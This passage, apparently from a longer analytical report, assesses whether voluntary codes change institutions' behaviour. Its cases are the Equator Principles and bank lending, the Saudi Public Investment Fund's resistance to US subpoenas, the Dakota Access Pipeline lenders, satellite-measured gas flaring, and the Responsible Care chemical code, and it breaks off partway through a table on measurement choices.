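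The final 35-point gap between adopters and other banks overstates the code's effect, since 30 of those points existed before anyone signed. The adopters' 20-point rise also overstates it, since banks that never signed rose by 15 points over the same years, perhaps because governments tightened their laws. Difference-in-differences subtracts the 15-point rise from the 20-point rise and attributes the remaining 5 points to the code.

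The method removes differences between the groups that stay constant, such as size or long-standing policies, but not differences that change over time. The 5-point estimate is right only if the adopters would also have gained 15 points without the code. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved in parallel in the years before adoption. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, though not proven.

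Comparing a bank's record before and after it joins can overstate the code's effect if the bank joins just after a scandal. Its record would probably have improved anyway after its worst year, and the campaigners who pushed it to sign may also have pushed it to assess more projects. The estimate would wrongly include both effects. It can also be too low if a bank starts assessing projects a year before it signs, in order to be ready, because this raises its "before" figure.

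Shared loans are a bigger problem in project finance. If an adopter and a non-adopter both lend to the same dam, the borrower carries out one assessment and both banks' records improve. If 10 of the non-adopters' 15 points came from such loans, both groups would have gained only 5 points without the code, and its true effect on adopters would be 15 points, three times the estimate. Contreras and colleagues describe non-adopters learning the procedures from partners in this way. They also report that the state-owned China Development Bank began briefings on joining after working more closely with Barclays, one of the first adopters.

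The estimate also depends on whether "the same change" means the same number of points or the same proportion. The non-adopters' share rose by 15 points, which was an increase of half. If the adopters' share would also have risen by half without the code, it would have reached 90 percent, and the code's estimated effect becomes minus 10 points. The result changes again if we compare the share of projects left unassessed. Among non-adopters, that share fell by about a fifth, from 70 to 55 percent. The same proportional fall among adopters would have left about 31 percent unassessed instead of 20, for an effect of plus 11 points. Arithmetic alone can't settle which version is right. The choice matters less when the two groups start out alike, so careful researchers look for non-adopters that resemble the adopters.

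### Two studies of real loans

Amiram, Gavious and colleagues, in *The Economic Consequences of Firms’ Commitment to ESG Practices*, come closest to this design. Among the largest American banks, Citi adopted the code in 2003, Bank of America in 2004, Wells Fargo in 2005 and J.P. Morgan in 2006. The researchers compared each bank's loans before and after adoption with loans from banks that joined later or never, matching loans by year and by the borrower's industry and credit standing. The sample has 17,643 loans to American companies from 2001 to 2007.

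After a bank adopted the code, its loan contracts were about 19 percentage points more likely to contain an environmental covenant, relative to the comparison loans, and their environmental passages grew by about 164 words. These results come from the 1,340 loans whose contracts the researchers could find and read. A covenant is better evidence than a policy statement because the bank can enforce it.

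Amiram and colleagues also found that after adoption, loans with environmental covenants were more likely to be renegotiated or end early. They interpret this as active enforcement. That is plausible, but their data don't show whether an environmental breach was the reason. Companies renegotiate loans for many reasons, including to get better terms.

The main puzzle is why the Principles would affect the loans in this study, which looks at commercial lending in general, when they covered no corporate loans until 2013. Amiram and colleagues argue that adopters hired specialists and wrote broader policies, and that these spread from project finance to the rest of the bank. In support, they found a larger effect on interest rates at lenders with project finance experience. But campaigners were also pressuring the adopters, which could have changed their ordinary lending even if they hadn't signed.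 The comparison group is also small, because the four banks accounted for 86 percent of loan transactions in the database during the adoption years.

In the other study, *Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks' Climate Commitments* (2026), Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues examined 269,412 records of syndicated lending by 59 large banks between 2015 and 2022. They scored each borrower from 0 to 100 by how much its industry, in its country, emits per unit of output. They mainly studied three climate commitments other than the Equator Principles. Lending shifted away from high-emission industries during the period, but banks that had signed a commitment did not shift more than the others.

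In the online appendix, Hale and colleagues repeat the test for the Equator Principles. In a simple comparison, signatories' borrowers scored 1.6 points higher than those of other banks, a statistically significant difference. When the researchers compared each bank only with itself, before and after signing, the difference fell to 0.1 points and was no longer significant. Signatories tended to lend to high-emission industries anyway, perhaps because such banks have more use for a code about risky projects, so the simple comparison doesn't show that the code made their lending dirtier.

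This is clear evidence of selection but weaker evidence that the code had no effect. The margin of error around the 0.1 estimate runs from roughly minus 3 to plus 3 points. Many of the large banks joined before 2015, so the sample has no data on them from before they joined. More importantly, the Principles never required banks to leave high-emission industries. A signatory can finance a coal plant if the company assesses it properly and meets the standards, so a bank could follow the code perfectly without changing its score on this index.

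Neither study provides much evidence about state-linked lenders. Hale and colleagues excluded government-owned banks. Amiram and colleagues left out the Export-Import Bank of the United States, which joined in 2011, because it does little of the kind of lending they studied.

### Share prices and cheaper loans

Much of the remaining research examines whether adopting the code benefits banks financially. In *Sustainable Project Finance, the Adoption of the Equator Principles and Shareholder Value* (2014), Eisenbach, Schiereck and colleagues used an event study, which compares a company's share price around an announcement with the price expected from movements in the wider market. Adopting banks' shares did better than expected. These banks also gained market share in project finance, although there was no evidence that they shut non-adopters out of lending syndicates. In 2007, Scholtens and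 Dam had found only that shareholders did not react negatively.

A share price reflects the profits that investors expect. Suppose one bank signs the code and then refuses to finance a lucrative dam because the company won't consult the villagers. Another signs, approves a thin assessment and makes the loan. Both gain the reputation but the first loses the income, so investors who care about profit should prefer the second. A rise in the share price therefore fits window dressing at least as well as it fits a binding code. A fall would have been better evidence that investors expected the code to bind. Contreras and colleagues cite a finding by Scholtens and Dam that hiring experts and checking a project costs a very small fraction of the fee a bank earns for its advice, which may explain why shareholders were not alarmed.

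The gain in market share is ambiguous too. It could mean that more projects now come under the code's standards, or that the banks best placed to grow were the ones that joined. Even if the code caused the growth, more lending by signatories does not necessarily mean less harm per project.

Borrowers also benefit, according to Amiram and colleagues, who estimate that adoption lowered the loan spread (the interest a borrower pays above a benchmark rate) by about 0.45 percentage points. That is a fifth of the average spread and would save about $1.4 million a year on a loan of average size. The estimate fell to 0.20 points, and was only weakly significant, when they compared each borrower only with itself. It was 0.35 points when they kept only firms that had borrowed from the adopting bank both before and after it adopted the principles. Part of the 0.45-point estimate may therefore come from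 a change in who borrowed.

Power and Tandja-M. (2025), in *Does it pay to be Green?*, found that project loans from adopters had lower spreads in international data, using methods meant to account for borrowers choosing their banks. These loans also attracted more lenders and more support from multilateral development banks. Power and Tandja-M. explain the lower spreads by suggesting that a company can show its commitment by choosing a demanding bank. They estimated that companies that switched to such banks only because new regulation encouraged it would not get the lower spreads. This suggests that the discount depends on the kind of company that chooses these banks, so selection occurs among clients as well as banks.

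Even if the code did cause a discount on loans, that would be poor evidence that it reduced harm. A lender charges less when it expects to lose less. Good paperwork and early consultation can protect a dam from lawsuits, protests and delays, which makes the loan safer even if the same number of families lose their homes. Cheaper loans could also lead companies to build more dams, increasing total harm even if each project does slightly less.

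### Results on the ground

Very few studies look at environmental or social results, and none described here measures them directly. Contreras and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no empirical study had shown whether, or how far, the code had advanced sustainable development.

Amiram and colleagues have since come closest. In the year after the loan, companies that borrowed from adopters gained about 8 points, relative to other borrowers, on a 100-point commercial rating of their efforts to reduce emissions. The rating covers a company's commitment as well as its efficiency, so it does not measure pollution. The researchers had ratings for only 3,042 of the 17,643 loans, and these were again mostly ordinary corporate loans, not loans for the large projects the code was written for.

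More recent work still examines only loan terms. Pasqua, Cojoianu and colleagues (2025) studied 832 banks in the euro area and 5,000 major polluters. They found that banks adjusted their lending terms for companies with large pollution footprints near protected natural areas, driven mainly by the banks' own biodiversity policies and their commitment to the Equator Principles. The finding is useful because it ties lending terms to specific places, but a polluter that pays more for its loan may still pollute as much as before.

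The code's reporting rules help explain the gap. A signatory has to provide a project's name, industry and country, and the year the deal closed, but only if the client agrees and local law allows it. It doesn't have to give the project's exact location or any later measurements. A researcher who wants to compare rivers or forests has to find the sites first, and then find similar projects that no signatory financed.

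In their 2006 revision, the signatories lowered the threshold for project finance from $50 million to $10 million, which brought a group of mid-sized projects under the code. A researcher could compare damage around those projects before and after the change, and then do the same for mid-sized projects that only non-signatories financed. This would remove some of the selection that affects the other studies, because banks that had already joined did so when the code covered only larger projects. Shared loans would still make the result less clear, as would any project whose client refused to let the bank publish its name.

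## Examining conduct when compliance is costly

Comparing thousands of loans can show a code's average effect. But codes mostly require what a competent institution would do anyway, so the average combines many loans for which compliance was easy with the few for which it required a sacrifice.

Suppose two banks have signed the same code and each considers 100 project loans. For 95 of them, local law already requires everything in the code. The other five would be profitable, but the code forbids them. One bank turns all five down and the other makes all five. Their overall compliance rates are 100 and 95 percent, but on the five loans where the code could have mattered, the rates are 100 percent and zero. Even if the code caused all five refusals, its average effect on the first bank's decisions would be only five percentage points, which a study with a margin of error of six points could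 not distinguish from no effect.

### Choosing cases before knowing how they ended

The news is the easiest place to find hard cases, but it gives a biased sample. A bank that finances a disaster makes headlines, while one that turns down a lucrative loan because of a code rarely does, so cases drawn from the news will mostly be failures even if the code often works. Cases drawn from signatories' own sustainability reports have the opposite bias.

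An assessor does better to start from a clause in the code and identify when obeying it would conflict with the institution's interests. For a fund that promises to meet disclosure rules abroad, those occasions are subpoenas and regulators' requests for information it would rather keep private. For a bank that promises its clients will consult Indigenous people, they are profitable projects that an affected community opposes. The assessor lists these occasions before looking up what the institution did, using records that exist regardless of the outcome, such as court dockets and permit applications. Estimating what the institution stood to lose by complying also helps, because refusing a loan that was likely to lose money is weak evidence that the code influenced the bank.

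A full list of the projects that commercial banks have considered is hard to compile, because Equator Principles signatories don't have to report the loans they refuse. Export credit agencies disclose more. Under an OECD recommendation, agencies in member countries publish basic details of their highest-risk projects at least 30 days before committing money, so an assessor can include projects that an agency later declined.

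Saudi Arabia's golf investments and the Dakota Access Pipeline both became scandals, so we can't use them to estimate how often signatories keep their promises. But we can make comparisons within each case without relying on its worst moment. The Saudi fund faced a series of demands for information about the same investments, first from a court and then from a legislature, so we can compare its responses. Seventeen banks had lent to the pipeline project, so we can compare what the banks that stayed did with what those that left did.

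### The Saudi fund that published a self-assessment and fought subpoenas

The Public Investment Fund has accepted the Santiago Principles without joining the forum that promotes them. *Governance investment*, a page on the fund's website, says that the fund "adopted" the principles "wholeheartedly" and cites its self-assessment as evidence that its practices match them. The fund has therefore made the same promise as a member, but the forum has no role in checking even that the fund keeps its self-assessment up to date.

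IFSWF's *Santiago Principles* includes among its objectives that funds comply with "all applicable regulatory and disclosure requirements" in the countries where they invest. For most investments this means routine filings, but compliance became more burdensome for the Saudi fund when Americans started asking about its investments in golf.

The first demand came in the LIV Golf lawsuit. The PGA Tour wanted documents and testimony from the fund, which allegedly owned 93 percent of LIV, and from its governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, who was also a government minister. In February 2023 a magistrate judge ordered both to comply, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *PGA v. LIV* describes. The fund asked a district judge to review the order, calling it "an extraordinary infringement on the sovereignty of a foreign state" in a brief quoted by Front Office Sports. The judge upheld the order. In June 2023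 the fund and the PGA Tour announced a plan to combine their golf businesses and ended the litigation, so nobody found out whether the court could have enforced the order.

That plan attracted the attention of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. In *Issuance of Subpoena to Saudi Arabian Public Investment Fund’s United States Subsidiary*, its chairman, Blumenthal (2023), wrote that the fund and its governor had repeatedly declined over three months to cooperate voluntarily. He therefore subpoenaed the fund's American subsidiary, USSA International. The subcommittee also subpoenaed McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group, Teneo and M. Klein, which had advised the fund.

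The fund responded by suing all four advisers in a Saudi court, which temporarily barred them from handing over the documents. The documents concerned the fund's investments in the United States, but the fund argued that they were "classified as confidential" and that releasing them would pose an "imminent threat to the Kingdom's sovereignty" (Blumenthal, 2024, *Memorandum from Chairman Blumenthal to Members of PSI*). At a February 2024 hearing, a Boston Consulting Group executive testified that the firm and its staff in Saudi Arabia risked criminal penalties if they disclosed such material without permission. The Hill's *Senate panel warns legal play by Saudi investment fund* reports that executives from all four firms said the fund was still their client.

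The fund's lawyers argued that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations was using the advisers to get around the limits on its power over a foreign state. The subcommittee's *The PGA Tour and LIV Deal* (2025), written by staff of what had become the minority party, described the same events as an effort to thwart the inquiry "at every turn". The staff were a party to the dispute, so their description of the fund's motives deserves some caution, but their account of its actions is more solid. The governor never appeared for a hearing or an interview, and the American subsidiary withheld documents.

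It is hard to say whether any of this breached the Santiago Principles. The objective covers only "applicable" requirements, and the fund disputed that these applied to it. The code is also subject to a fund's home law, so the fund could point to Saudi secrecy rules. A fund can apparently lose in an American court, refuse a Senate committee and still claim full compliance. But the fund resisted each demand as far as it could, which is strong evidence that the code didn't make it disclose anything it wanted to keep private.

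The fund's argument in the Saudi court also fits poorly with the code's central claim that these funds are ordinary commercial investors, because an ordinary investor's files on a golf business are not a matter of national sovereignty. But the argument alone doesn't prove that the investment was political. Lawyers tend to make every argument available to them, and Saudi secrecy law may be broad enough to cover routine business records.

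### A perfect score and its loss

The fund's score on Global SWF's scoreboard kept rising throughout these events, reaching 96 percent in July 2024, a few months after the Senate hearing, and 100 percent in 2025. Global SWF attributes the four-point increase to the fund's new annual updates on environmental and social matters. None of the scoreboard's 25 questions is about how a fund responds to a court or a legislature, so the rising scores were not an error.

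In 2026 the Saudi fund was not among the nine perfect scorers. Global SWF (2026) did not explain the change or give the fund's score in its public announcement. The most likely reason is that Global SWF changed three questions that year to cover relative financial performance, statements of carbon emissions and artificial intelligence. A fund could miss one of these without having become less open. The Saudi fund may instead have lost a point on an old question.

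In July 2026 USSA International (2026), the subsidiary that had withheld documents from the Senate, announced that the fund had ranked joint first among Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds for the fourth year in a row. The announcement is public partly because American law requires agents of foreign governments to file their publicity with the Justice Department. The ranking may be accurate, but it works as window dressing because it gives the fund a reputation for good governance that its conduct under subpoena did nothing to earn.

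### Human rights and political aims

Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that the fund had "facilitated and benefited from human rights abuses". It wrote that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who controls the fund, had used its economic power to commit serious violations and its investments in foreign sport to repair his reputation. BHRC, a business and human rights organisation, recorded no response from the fund to a separate report on remedy in Saudi Arabia. Several banks did not respond either, so little can be inferred from the fund's silence.

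These findings come from Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, rather than a court, and the Santiago Principles contain no human rights standard. The findings matter because the Principles are meant to keep a fund's managers independent of the government that owns it. The fund claims "financial and administrative independence" on its website, but also says there that it reports to the government's Council of Economic and Development Affairs. The crown prince chairs the fund. If Human Rights Watch is right about how he has used it, the fund has little independence in practice.

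Politicians in 2007 feared that sovereign funds would invest for political ends, but portfolio data alone rarely show whether a fund has done so. IFSWF's *Concentration and Convergence* (2026) reports that GIC, one of Singapore's funds, cut its exposure to the Asia-Pacific region from 28 percent in March 2024 to 22 percent two years later, while its exposure to the Americas rose from 44 to 53 percent. This could be a deliberate response to geopolitics or reflect rising American share prices and the appeal of AI companies. IFSWF leaves the question open. A fund seeking only returns might have ended up with much the same portfolio as one following its government's foreign policy.

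Investing at home is not a clear sign that a fund is violating the code either. Global SWF puts the Saudi fund's domestic allocation at 79 percent, compared with Qatar's 25 percent. A government that sets up a fund to develop its own economy is openly pursuing a political goal, and the code permits this if the fund publishes the policy.

Deals in which political aims conflicted with profit are more informative. The fund's golf investment may have been one. A large loss would not prove it, because commercial investors also lose money on sport. An assessor would need to see what returns the fund expected when it invested and what other reasons its managers wrote down. The Senate was asking for roughly this kind of record.

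### The banks that financed the Dakota Access Pipeline

According to BankTrack, 17 banks signed a $2.5 billion loan in August 2016 for the Dakota Access Pipeline and a connecting pipeline. The route crossed the Missouri River near the reservation of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, which opposed it. Citi, Mizuho, Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ and TD Bank led the loan. All four had adopted the Equator Principles, as had most of the other lenders.

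*Raising the bar* (2018), a critique of the code by the investor Hermes Investment Management, reports that the banks maintained they had followed it. They may have been right, because the Principles relied mainly on national law for projects in rich countries. A bank could therefore treat American permits as sufficient and ask little more about whether the tribe had been heard.

After large protests, the lenders reexamined the Dakota Access project. ING, a Dutch bank, says that it and the other lenders commissioned an outside expert on human rights. DNB, Norway's largest bank, met representatives of the tribe and pushed for an independent investigation. A DNB executive then said the outcome suggested that the project's attempts at consultation "have been inadequate" (quoted in Fortune, 2017). DNB had signed the code, and the project's lenders said the project complied with it. Both statements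 can be true only because the code required so little in the United States, so Dakota Access is better evidence of a gap in the rules than of a breach.

DNB and ING sold their shares of the loan in March 2017, and BNP Paribas (2017) announced its sale in April. BankTrack lists ABN AMRO, BayernLB and Nordea as sellers too, but none of the four lead banks.

The pipeline kept its funding when banks sold their shares of the loan, because the buyers took their place. ING and BNP Paribas had each held $120 million, together a little under a tenth of the loan. DNB would not name its buyer. Construction had resumed by the time of the sales, and the pipeline began commercial service in June. The sales still had some value for the people affected. ING let the tribe choose whether the bank should keep its share and continue pressing the company, or sell. According to ING, the tribe preferred a sale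 because lenders had less influence once construction had restarted and a sale would support its call for respectful dialogue.

It's doubtful that the Principles caused the sales. They did not require a bank to sell a loan it considered compliant, and the lead banks had signed the same text but did not sell. All six sellers were European, which suggests that customers and campaigners at home had some influence, but other European lenders kept their loans. The code may have helped indirectly, by giving these banks specialist staff and a habit of asking about consultation, though concern for reputation alone could also explain the sales.

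The code gave the tribe no right to the conversation that ING offered, and other lenders could have declined to meet the tribe without breaching the code.

### Changing the code after the protests

In May 2017 ten signatories wrote to the Equator Principles Association, which runs the code, asking for "significant improvement" to avoid similar situations. They included ABN AMRO and BNP Paribas, which had announced sales, and five Dakota Access lenders that are not on BankTrack's list of sellers: BBVA, Crédit Agricole, Intesa Sanpaolo, Natixis and Société Générale. BankTrack notes that the lead banks did not sign. The association had announced a working group on the distinction between rich countries and others four days before the letter's date.

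A bank gave up much less by signing the letter than by selling its loan. Stronger rules would apply to future projects and to the bank's competitors as well, so it could keep its income from Dakota Access and still ask for reform. That isn't necessarily cynical, because a bank that wants to turn down such loans has good reason to want the same rule to bind its rivals, who would otherwise take the business.

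The fourth version of the Principles kept the list of rich countries but added that, for projects in those countries, a bank must consider whether the International Finance Corporation's standards should guide it on particular risks, alongside national law. If a company proposed the same pipeline today, its lenders would find it harder to treat American permits as sufficient. But the bank still decides whether the extra standards are needed, and on a profitable loan it has an interest in deciding that they are not.

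### State-linked lenders inside and outside the code

Several banks in the dispute had government owners. The Norwegian state owns about a third of DNB, and Bavaria owns most of BayernLB. The Dutch state was then the majority owner of both ABN AMRO and FMO, a development bank that signed the letter. State-linked lenders were therefore among the quicker to object here. But they all came from democracies where voters cared about the pipeline, so we can infer little from their behavior about banks whose owners face no such pressure.

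The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, another of the 17 lenders, had not adopted the Principles, and BankTrack does not list it among the sellers. Some signatories left the loan, but the four lead banks, which had also signed, are not listed among the sellers either. The Chinese bank could also rely on the same project review as the other lenders. Its conduct here is therefore not evidence that membership makes a difference.

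Fairly few export credit agencies have joined the code. Denmark's joined in 2004, Canada's in 2007, Australia's in 2009, the Export-Import Bank of the United States in 2011 and Britain's in 2016. All of these countries belong to the OECD, whose recommendation on export credits already directs agencies to screen projects for environmental and social harm, largely against the same international standards. Joining probably changed less for them than it would for a lender with no such rules. This is another selection effect, so the Principles deserve only limited credit for these agencies' good conduct.

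The Chinese members are mostly mid-sized banks. Industrial Bank, whose largest shareholder has been the finance department of Fujian province, joined in 2008, and Bank of Jiangsu followed in 2017. By 2025, China's four largest banks, the Export-Import Bank of China and the China Development Bank had still not joined, despite the China Development Bank's earlier briefings on the subject. These institutions have financed many of the dams, mines and power stations that the code was written for.

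Banks that don't join a voluntary code can still be subject to other rules. In 2012 China's banking regulator instructed banks to follow international practice on their overseas projects, and an order from the state might well influence a state-owned bank more than a code written in the West. Outsiders rarely see the loan files that would show whether a bank obeyed. But they can identify contested projects from permits, court cases and borrowers' documents in the host country, then find out which lenders withdrew, which demanded changes and which paid out on schedule.

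## Measuring physical results without relying on signatories' reports

Gas burning at an oil field is visible from space, unlike a bank's loan files. When signatories to a code promise a physical result, such as burning less gas, an assessor can measure it without trusting their reports. Working out whether the code caused the result is harder, and the answer can depend on the measure used.

### The pledge to end routine flaring

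Oil usually comes out of the ground with some natural gas. An operator with no pipeline or buyer for the gas often flares it, or burns it on site. In 2015 the World Bank launched an initiative whose endorsers promise to end routine flaring by 2030. *Zero Routine Flaring by 2030* counts 36 governments and 60 oil companies as endorsers, not including Libya's government, which joined later. The state-owned companies include Saudi Aramco (2019), Qatar Petroleum and Malaysia's Petronas (both 2021), and Indonesia's Pertamina (2024), with the year each joined in parentheses. The promise covers only routine flaring, so an operator that burns gas in an emergency has not broken it.

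The world is far from meeting the target. Flaring rose for the third year in a row in 2025, to 167 billion cubic metres, according to the World Bank's *2026 Global Gas Flaring Tracker Report*. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, calculated in its *Flaring Update 2025* that flaring would need to fall by 23 percent a year to meet it. But a missed global target doesn't prove that the pledge had no effect.

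### Turning heat into cubic metres

The estimates come from infrared sensors on American weather satellites. The World Bank's *Global Gas Flaring Data* explains that analysts keep only heat sources above 1,100°C, which excludes forest fires and even volcanoes. They fit each reading to the curve that physics predicts for a hot object, which gives the flame's temperature and area. These two numbers determine how much heat it radiates:

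radiant heat = σ × temperature⁴ × area

Here σ is a physical constant and the temperature is in kelvin. A flame of 10 square metres at 1,800 kelvin (about 1,530°C) radiates roughly 6 megawatts.

The last step is to convert heat into a volume of gas. For years the analysts did this with country-level statistics of mixed quality, which made the satellite estimates less independent than they appeared. The World Bank's *Updating the Global Gas Flaring Tracker and Data Methodology* (2026) describes a better method from researchers at the Colorado School of Mines, who compared satellite readings with metered gas at a test site in Oklahoma. Across 36 test flares, radiant heat rose in proportion to the gas burned, and this relationship explained 92 percent of the variation.

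The old method overestimated small flares and underestimated large ones. Correcting it raised the nine largest flaring countries' estimated share of the 2024 total from 76 to 83 percent, and the global estimate for that year from 151 to 157 billion cubic metres. Comparing the 2025 figure with the old 2024 figure therefore gives an 11 percent rise, when the actual rise was about 6 percent.

National figures provide a rough check on satellite estimates. Nigeria's regulator metered 6.08 billion cubic metres of flared gas in 2025, compared with a satellite estimate of 6.6 billion, as Anyaogu (2026) reports in *Russia, Iran lead surge in gas flaring*. Russia's statistics office put that country's flaring at 25.1 billion. The satellite figure must be at least about 28 billion, because Russia had the largest share of the roughly 84 billion estimated for Russia, Iran and Iraq together. Part of the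 gap may come from what each source counts, since the satellite total includes plants that liquefy gas for export. Both sources show that Russian flaring rose.

Satellite measurements of flaring can also make a site look cleaner than it is. If a flare goes out while the gas keeps flowing, the satellite records less flaring, but the site is releasing methane, which warms the climate far more than the carbon dioxide from burning it. Researchers now follow each site over many years and look for suspicious gaps in its flaring. The same records help them tell routine flaring from occasional flaring, but the headline totals still combine the two.

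### Did the pledge reduce flaring?

A country's total flaring depends heavily on how much oil it produces, so the World Bank also reports flaring intensity, the volume of gas flared per barrel of oil produced. Global intensity was 5.1 cubic metres per barrel in 2024. In Nigeria, flaring and oil production both rose by 8 percent in 2025, so intensity barely changed, according to The Whistler's *Nigeria, Eight Others Responsible For 83% Global Flaring*.

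Between 2012 and 2024, flaring intensity fell by 12 percent in countries that had endorsed the pledge and rose by 25 percent in countries that had not. Zubin Bamji, who manages the World Bank's flaring program, said this proves that commitments deliver results, according to Energyworth Online's *The uphill battle against flaring and methane emissions*. The pledge may well have contributed to this large gap, but the comparison can't establish how much.

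The comparison starts three years before the pledge existed and credits endorsers with improvements they made before joining. Bamji singled out Brazil, Colombia, Egypt, Indonesia and Kazakhstan for cutting both flaring and intensity by around 30 percent since 2012. But Colombia joined only in March 2023, about eleven years into its twelve-year record. Pertamina's own signature likewise explains almost none of Indonesia's progress up to 2024, though the country's government is also an endorser.

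The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the endorsers were already improving. An assessor could test this with a difference-in-differences analysis of the annual country data, using governments that hadn't yet joined as the control group. The test would be weakest for the earliest endorsers, because the modern satellite data start in 2012. Older satellites recorded flares from 1992, but with much larger errors.

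Endorsers also had other reasons to improve. The World Bank's current flaring program, which offers grants and advice on regulation, works in 17 countries, including all of Bamji's five examples except Colombia, but it started too recently to explain most of the decline since 2012. Kazakhstan's own policies better explain its record. The country cut flaring by 87 percent between 2012 and 2025, which the World Bank attributes to sustained regulatory pressure, government commitment and investment in infrastructure. The pledge may have strengthened that commitment, but a determined regulator could have produced much the same result without the pledge.

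The non-endorsers' record is just as hard to interpret. Libya was outside the initiative for the whole period and spent much of it in civil conflict. Its flaring intensity was higher in 2024 than in 2012. Yet the volume of gas it flared fell in 2024, as did Algeria's, which the trade magazine Oil Review Middle East attributes mainly to lower oil production in both countries. Volume can therefore fall because oil production has shut down, and intensity can rise because of war damage, whether or not a country is trying to flare less.

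Sanctions can have a similar effect, because they make it harder to buy equipment or borrow money for gas projects. Iran and Venezuela, both under American sanctions for much of the period, flared more gas per barrel in 2024 than in 2012. But Oil Review Middle East reports that most of the other top flaring countries did too, so sanctions are at most part of the explanation. Governments at war or under sanctions are also probably less likely to sign a World Bank pledge, and this selection effect could explain part of the 25 percent rise among non-endorsers.

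Some countries don't fit the averages well. Nigeria's regulator says the country's commitment to the 2030 target "remains firm", but Nigeria's intensity was higher in 2024 than in 2012. The United States almost halved its intensity over the same period. It also made the largest absolute cut of any country in 2025. The World Bank attributes much of that cut to a new pipeline in Texas, which, unlike a pledge, gives operators a way to sell the gas.

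The national oil companies themselves are harder to judge because the tracker mainly compares countries. Saudi Aramco produces nearly all of Saudi Arabia's oil, so the country's figures are a fair guide to the company's conduct. This doesn't work in countries where state and private companies share the fields. The World Bank also publishes estimates for individual flare sites, which an assessor could match to their operators, but it warns that its information about field operators may be out of date.

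### Responsible Care before outside audits

The research on Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code, covers only private companies, but it deals much better with selection. It uses the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which chemical plants must report their emissions. The companies supply the numbers, so this evidence is less independent than a satellite image. But members and non-members report under the same rules, and the trade association that runs the code has no control over the data.

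King and Lenox used these reports from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount they expected from a plant of its size in its part of the industry.

Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members in 1990. That partly reflects who already belonged to the trade association, which had enrolled all its members in the code. But the firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than those that stayed out.

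After the code began, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to similar plants. Non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, the difference in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left. They therefore have stronger evidence that the code failed to speed up improvement than that it made members worse. Meanwhile, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half.

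Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove the selection problem by looking for something that makes a firm more likely to join but doesn't directly affect pollution at the plant under study. In their example, New Jersey regulators force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, which makes joining the code cheaper for the whole company. Dow may then join, bringing in its Louisiana plant even though nothing has changed in Louisiana. If the code works, pollution at the Louisiana plant should fall relative to similar plants whose owners did not join. The method assumes that cleaner techniques don't spread from one plant to the other, which the researchers checked with statistical tests.

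In early results from 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership didn't reduce pollution per employee, and in several models it raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 percent. In the version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 percent. The average plant was cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year at the time, so the increase offset roughly four years of normal progress.

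The size of that unfavorable estimate deserves some caution because it depends on how well the researchers adjusted for differences between members and non-members. In the early data, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year in the 1990s, compared with 2.6 percent for non-members. That simple comparison strongly favors the code, but members differed in ways that affected pollution, and federal rules were forcing some plants to install better controls whether or not their owners had joined. Still, King and Lenox used a different method and also found no benefit.

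### Why poor performers join

A dirty firm has more to gain from such a code than a clean one because it is more likely to face lawsuits and campaigns, and it has more to learn from its peers. It also gives up little by joining if nobody expels members that fail to improve. Once it has joined and the outside pressure eases, it can put less effort into cutting pollution, which is one way a code could make its members worse.

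Membership brought rewards that didn't depend on cutting pollution. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?*, found that members' plants received fewer planned workplace safety inspections, which a plant's current performance does not trigger. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other chemical companies after the industry created the code.

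Responsible Care may still have reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. When they matched members' plants with similar non-members' plants, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants.

An assessor would therefore call the code a failure if they looked only at pollution and a success if they looked only at accidents. The results probably differ because accidents are expensive for the firm itself. An explosion destroys equipment and makes the news, while a plant can release slightly more of a toxic chemical than its neighbor for years without anyone noticing. Shared safety advice helped members prevent accidents, which they already wanted to do.

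### What certification changed

In 2002 the trade association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early version of a study of the change, auditors visited headquarters and plants to check that each company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking progress. The standard set no limits on plants' emissions, so a company could pass with a well-run system and high emissions.

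The final version of the study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after certification began. It found no statistically significant effect on emissions across 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

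These studies measure what certification added, so they don't rule out an earlier effect of the code. They could also miss improvements that members made between the 2002 announcement and the first audits. But they weaken the case for outside audits as a general remedy, because Responsible Care modeled its certification on ISO 14001, the standard whose better results had suggested that audits help. Audits can establish that a company has the procedures it claims, but this won't reduce pollution if the procedures require very little.

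The code also had less left to achieve. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the activities in the original code, up from 13 percent in 1988, so a member could comply with most of the code by obeying the law.

### Choosing what to measure

The table lists three choices that an assessor faces when measuring a physical result, and how each option can mislead.

| Choice | Measure | How it can flatter a signatory | How it can be unfair to a signatory |
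|---|---|---|---|
| Amount or intensity | Absolute amount | A war or recession cuts output | Output grows faster than the signatory can clean up |
| | Intensity | Output grows and total pollution grows with it | Output falls faster than pollution |
| Source of data | Self-reported | The signatory leaves out or underestimates emissions | A careful signatory reports more than careless rivals do |
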